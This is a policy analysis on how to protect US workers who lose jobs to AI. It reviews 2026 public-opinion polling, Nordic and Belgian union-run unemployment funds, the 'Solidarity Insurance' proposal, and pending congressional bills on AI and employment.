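Americans in both parties are worried about AI. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and people had little confidence in either party to manage it (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Nearly 80 percent told the same pollsters that protecting workers was extremely or very important, as Blake reports. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a survey of more than 7,300 adults that month, in which overall sentiment about AI was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. People expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to add jobs.

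Most would rather slow AI than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Some union leaders want to go further. Futurism's *Injury to One* describes an event with Senator Bernie Sanders where the heads of several large unions backed a call to pause AI development until there are adequate safety nets for displaced workers.

The broadest survey of specific policies comes from the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which develops economic policies for AI. With the pollster Blue Rose Research, it asked 56,000 people about 79 ideas and reported the results in CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). Respondents read short arguments for and against each idea and then had to choose a side. Because nobody could answer "don't know", the share in favour follows directly from net support, the gap between supporters and opponents:

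share in favour = (100 + net support) / 2

The dozen most popular ideas each had net support of at least 40 points, so at least 70 percent of respondents backed each one. Of the 79 ideas, 61 kept a majority. Policies on training and the labour market were the most popular, and respondents strongly supported retraining and compensation for workers affected by automation. Taxes and public ownership were less popular, and CSAIP thinks people find them less familiar.

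CSAIP doesn't compare the ideas that mentioned AI with those that didn't, but the figures allow it. Of the 48 ideas that mentioned AI, 31 won majority support, compared with 30 of the 31 that didn't mention it. The two groups contain different policies, so the mention of AI may not explain the gap, but there is no sign here that naming AI makes a worker programme more popular.

Forced-choice questions probably overstate support, since some respondents would have said they had no opinion if given that option. CSAIP also warns that popular policies may not be effective. Retraining, for example, polls well but on average restores only a small part of what displaced workers lose. A government that relied on retraining might win approval at first, then lose it when trainees' pay failed to recover.

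The survey covers the whole public, including many people whose jobs AI is unlikely to threaten. The most exposed workers may want something different, and they have few organisations to speak for them. Brookings found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI are less likely to belong to a union. Fewer than 6 percent of private-sector employees belong to one.

Public concern may not yet be strong enough to move Congress. Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, writes in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that AI is still a lower-tier concern in Blue Rose's polling but is rising faster than any other issue. He expects it to be among voters' main economic worries by the 2028 presidential primaries.

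### How union-run funds build their own defenders

In Denmark and Sweden, unions run the funds that most insured workers belong to, so they have their own reasons to defend unemployment insurance. TAA had no large organisation with such a stake in it. Scholars call the Danish and Swedish arrangement the Ghent system, after the Belgian city that began to subsidise union funds in 1901.

Craft unions set up the earliest unemployment funds in the late nineteenth century, and many went bankrupt. Workers in safe jobs stayed out to avoid the fees, and each fund covered a single trade, so a slump in that trade could empty it. Governments addressed both problems by paying for most of the benefits. In Finland, government finances 94 percent of the benefits and members' fees cover 6 percent, according to People's Policy Project's *Is the Ghent unemployment system a good idea* (2023). Fees are low enough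 that joining is worthwhile even for a worker in a safe job, and the whole economy shares the cost of a slump in one industry.

People can usually join an unemployment insurance fund without joining a union, but most join both. Members have a reason to stay in the union when they lose their jobs, and the union gets credit for the benefit. Høgedahl and Kongshøj (2016) note that Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Iceland have the highest rates of union membership in the world, and that researchers have linked this to the funds.

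Strong unions might also have brought about the funds, instead of the other way round. Rasmussen and Pontusson (2016), in *Working-class strength by institutional design?*, tested this with data on about twenty countries from 1870 to 1970. They compared changes in union density, the share of workers who belong to a union:

effect = (change in density in countries that adopted the system) − (change over the same years in countries that did not)

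If density rose from 30 to 40 percent in the countries that adopted the system and from 15 to 25 percent in the others, the effect would be zero, even though the adopters had stronger unions throughout.

Rasmussen and Pontusson found that introducing union-run unemployment insurance had no lasting effect on the share of workers in unions, which had tended to rise before a country adopted the system. The gap in union membership between Sweden and Norway, which other researchers had cited in support of the system, opened between 1920 and 1934, when Norway had union-run funds and Sweden had no unemployment insurance. Sweden introduced the system in 1934, but many unions boycotted it until the state raised its subsidy in 1941. Using data from 1930 to 2005, Rasmussen and Pontusson did find a strong effect on membership, but only where taxes paid most of the funds' costs.

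The subsidy makes union-linked unemployment insurance funds attractive, and a hostile government can cut it. In January 2007 Sweden's new centre-right government sharply raised the fees that workers paid to their funds. Unions lost 8 percent of their members in two years, and the share of workers who belonged to a union fell by 6 percentage points. From 2008 the government tied each fund's fee more closely to unemployment among its members, so the workers most likely to need insurance had to pay the most for it. Bandau (2018) argues that governments led by market-liberal parties sped up the decline of unions by loosening the link between unions and unemployment insurance, while left-wing parties opposed the changes.

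The Swedish funds survived, but by 2018 only about one in four unemployed people received the earnings-related benefit. About 30 percent of Swedish workers and about 15 percent of Finnish workers do not belong to a fund. Many of them are young or badly paid, and they can get only a lower flat payment. Danish governments have also shortened benefits, although unions are strong there too.

Belgium shows even more clearly that unions can help run a benefit without being able to protect it. Belgian unions help pay out unemployment benefits, but the national employment service expects around 194,000 people to lose theirs in 2026 under government reforms, according to The Brussels Times' *De Wever reforms leading to 'unjustified' erosion of rights in Belgium* (2026).

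Norway replaced its union funds with a state system between 1938 and 1946. Its unions have fewer members than those of its neighbours but are still strong by international standards. People's Policy Project, a left-wing American think tank, recommends Norway's approach because a state system covers people without requiring them to sign up.

### The proposal for "Solidarity Insurance"

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a Columbia political scientist who has worked at the US Department of Labor, proposes a US version of the Ghent system in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026). Workers could choose between their state's unemployment insurance and a fund run by a union or another certified worker organisation. The fund would pay benefits, help people find jobs and connect them with training. Employers and workers would finance it through payroll contributions, the federal government would add a subsidy,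 and the state would transfer enough money to cover the benefits of anyone who chose the fund. Funds could charge for additional services.

PERI's *Solidarity Insurance*, a longer policy agenda from an economic research institute at the University of Massachusetts, adds more generous benefits that would replace 60 percent of earlier pay for at least six months. Taxes on AI platforms would fund extra benefits for people displaced by AI. Workers could also claim if they went on strike or quit because their conditions had badly deteriorated, including through AI. *Solidarity Insurance* estimates that reforms of this kind might raise employers' average payroll cost for unemployment insurance from about 0.6 to about 2 percent of wages. For the 52-year-old on $52,000, the employer's cost would rise from about $312 to about $1,040 a year.

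Some American evidence supports a smaller role for unions and other worker organisations. During the Biden administration, the Department of Labor paid such groups in Maine to help unemployed people claim benefits. Hertel-Fernandez, in *A Solidarity Net, Not a Safety Net*, reports that more people got benefits, and got them faster and with less stress. The people helped may also have become more interested in organising at work, though that finding is more tentative. In 1937 the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, told its unions to set up committees to help laid-off members claim benefits. In Schenectady, New York, the union office kept the application forms, filled them in with members and chased late cheques.

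It is less clear whether unions could run whole funds. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and Rasmussen and Pontusson's results suggest that strong unions came before the system in Europe. A claims clerk would probably have no union in the industry to join, and builders or nurses running a fund might know little about office vacancies. Hertel-Fernandez sees low membership as a reason for the reform, and European data from after 1930 offer some support for this view, provided the subsidy is large and stays large.

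Not joining a fund would do less harm than in Finland or Sweden, because people who didn't join would stay in the state system. If the state covered the standard benefits, a slump in one industry wouldn't bankrupt a fund, but it could still overwhelm the fund's advisers. A fund for office workers would face its heaviest demand for retraining and job-search help just when AI had cut the number of office jobs.

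Critics also worry that the people running a fund might mismanage it. Worker-run benefits have some conservative support, and American Compass' *Permit workers to administer their own employee benefits through organizations they control* argues that a fund that abused its members' trust would lose them to competitors and face legal penalties. But competition works slowly, and a laid-off worker whose payments are late can't wait for a better fund to open.

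Benefits for strikers are probably the greatest threat to the proposal's survival. Employers pay the payroll tax, so they would help finance strikes against themselves. When European governments began subsidising union funds, they typically made the unions stop using unemployment insurance to support strikers. Adding strike pay to a scheme that half the country's politicians already distrust would give them a strong reason to repeal it. CSAIP's polling found that at least half of voters supported Solidarity Insurance after hearing arguments on both sides, but that is a thin margin for a programme meant to last decades.

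PERI's agenda also suggests a way to change unemployment insurance without Congress. A future president's labour department could interpret the Social Security Act to let states have unions run the programme. That would be quicker than passing a law, but the next administration could reverse the interpretation.

### What Congress and the states have done

Congress has introduced many bills on AI and jobs but has not enacted a new benefit for displaced workers. NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* counted roughly half a dozen competing Democratic approaches to public worries about AI.

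| Bill | Introduced by | What workers would get |
|---|---|---|
| AI layoff reporting, November 2025 | Senators Hawley (Republican) and Warner (Democrat) | Public information on AI-related job losses |
| Investing in American Workers Act, December 2025 | Senator Warner | Training, through tax incentives for employers |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act, March 2026 | Senators of both parties | Proposals from a commission |
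| National Workforce Transition Fund Act, July 2026 | Senator Warner | Training and education backed by a national board |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act, August 2026 | Three House Democrats | Publicly funded jobs |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act, September 2026 | Senator Kelly (Democrat) | Training, paid work that carries a credential, and a stronger safety net |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, October 2026 | Senator Wyden and three other Democrats | Higher and longer unemployment benefits, and income while retraining |

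The bills with sponsors from both parties cost little and pay workers nothing. Senator Mark Warner (2026) presents the commission as a way to find practical solutions, and Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes a separate push for better statistics by one senator from each party. The bills that would tax companies or pay people come from Democrats. Warner's July bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), falls between these two groups because it would fund courses but not replace lost wages.

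Kelly's bill would create a dedicated federal trust fund, which AI companies would pay for (Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026)). It has the widest published list of backers. Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes Al Sharpton, the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, Gina Raimondo, and Erika McEntarfer, who used to run the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, supports Wyden's bill. According to Blake, that bill would include a pilot scheme to help pay for tuition and would give workers up to two years of income support while they retrain.

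Opposition comes mainly from the right, including Gramm and Solon, and Republicans control the Senate committee that would have to approve Wyden's bill. Democrats disagree about whether to fund jobs, training or unemployment insurance, so even a Democratic majority might not settle the matter quickly.

States have moved faster, but mostly by requiring employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs. Brookings also points to early state policies on retraining rights and on keeping people involved in automated decisions, but none of these state measures replaces lost pay.

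Apprenticeships are the main exception to the partisan split. Brookings reports that states led by either party are expanding them and that employers like them, which gives the programs a defender with money and influence. Apprenticeships would do little for the 52-year-old who needs an income now, but they could help young people whom firms have stopped hiring.

### Where durability conflicts with speed and targeting

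A programme for workers who lose work to AI would have the best chance of lasting if Congress built it into unemployment insurance, with no end date and with benefits linked to wages. Wyden's bill would tie each state's maximum benefit to its average wage, so legislators would have to vote to cut benefits rather than let inflation erode them.

A dedicated source of money would also help, but passing a law to create one isn't enough. The 1974 trade law set up a trust fund that was supposed to grow with imports, and no administration ever put it into operation. Who pays also matters. A tax on AI companies is easier to pass because most voters see no cost to themselves, but it gives a few rich firms a strong motive to get it repealed. A payroll contribution costs more people a little but gives them a claim to the benefit. It is probably safer in the long run and harder to get through Congress.

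Extending benefits for everyone who loses a job could cost about seventeen times as much as extending them only for people in announced AI layoffs. The narrow version looks easier to defend in a budget debate, but it would have about one-seventeenth as many claimants and turn many applicants away. Margalit's findings suggest that such refusals are politically damaging.

Leibenluft recommends erring on the side of including too many people. This could be politically risky, since Congress cut TAA payments in 1981, the year after approvals surged. Social Security costs far more than TAA ever did and has survived, so a high cost doesn't necessarily end a program. A sudden jump in cost is more dangerous when most voters don't expect ever to claim benefits.

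Requiring contributions makes people feel they have earned a benefit, but it excludes those who have never had the chance to contribute, such as a 23-year-old whom no firm hires. The separate jobseeker allowance in Wyden's bill would cover some of these people. It would also be the part of the bill most exposed to later cuts, because its recipients would be young, scattered and without a contribution record to point to. Paying it through the same offices and under the same law as ordinary unemployment insurance would make it harder to cut separately.

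Dynan and colleagues expect that faster job losses would increase public pressure for a response, so Congress may be most willing to act during a wave of layoffs. Laws written in an emergency usually expire, as the pandemic unemployment programmes did. But they are also the most likely to pass, and refusing a temporary benefit in the hope of a permanent one would leave people without income in the meantime. Congress could avoid this choice by passing permanent rules beforehand that expand benefits automatically in a slump, but it would have to do so while unemployment is near 4 percent and most voters are worried about other things.

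Union-run funds would take longest to set up, since worker organisations would need to win certification, hire staff and enrol people. The funds couldn't pay claims at scale within a year or two of a shock. Helping people apply to the state system, as the organisations in Maine did, could begin much sooner and would give unions some experience before they managed the money.
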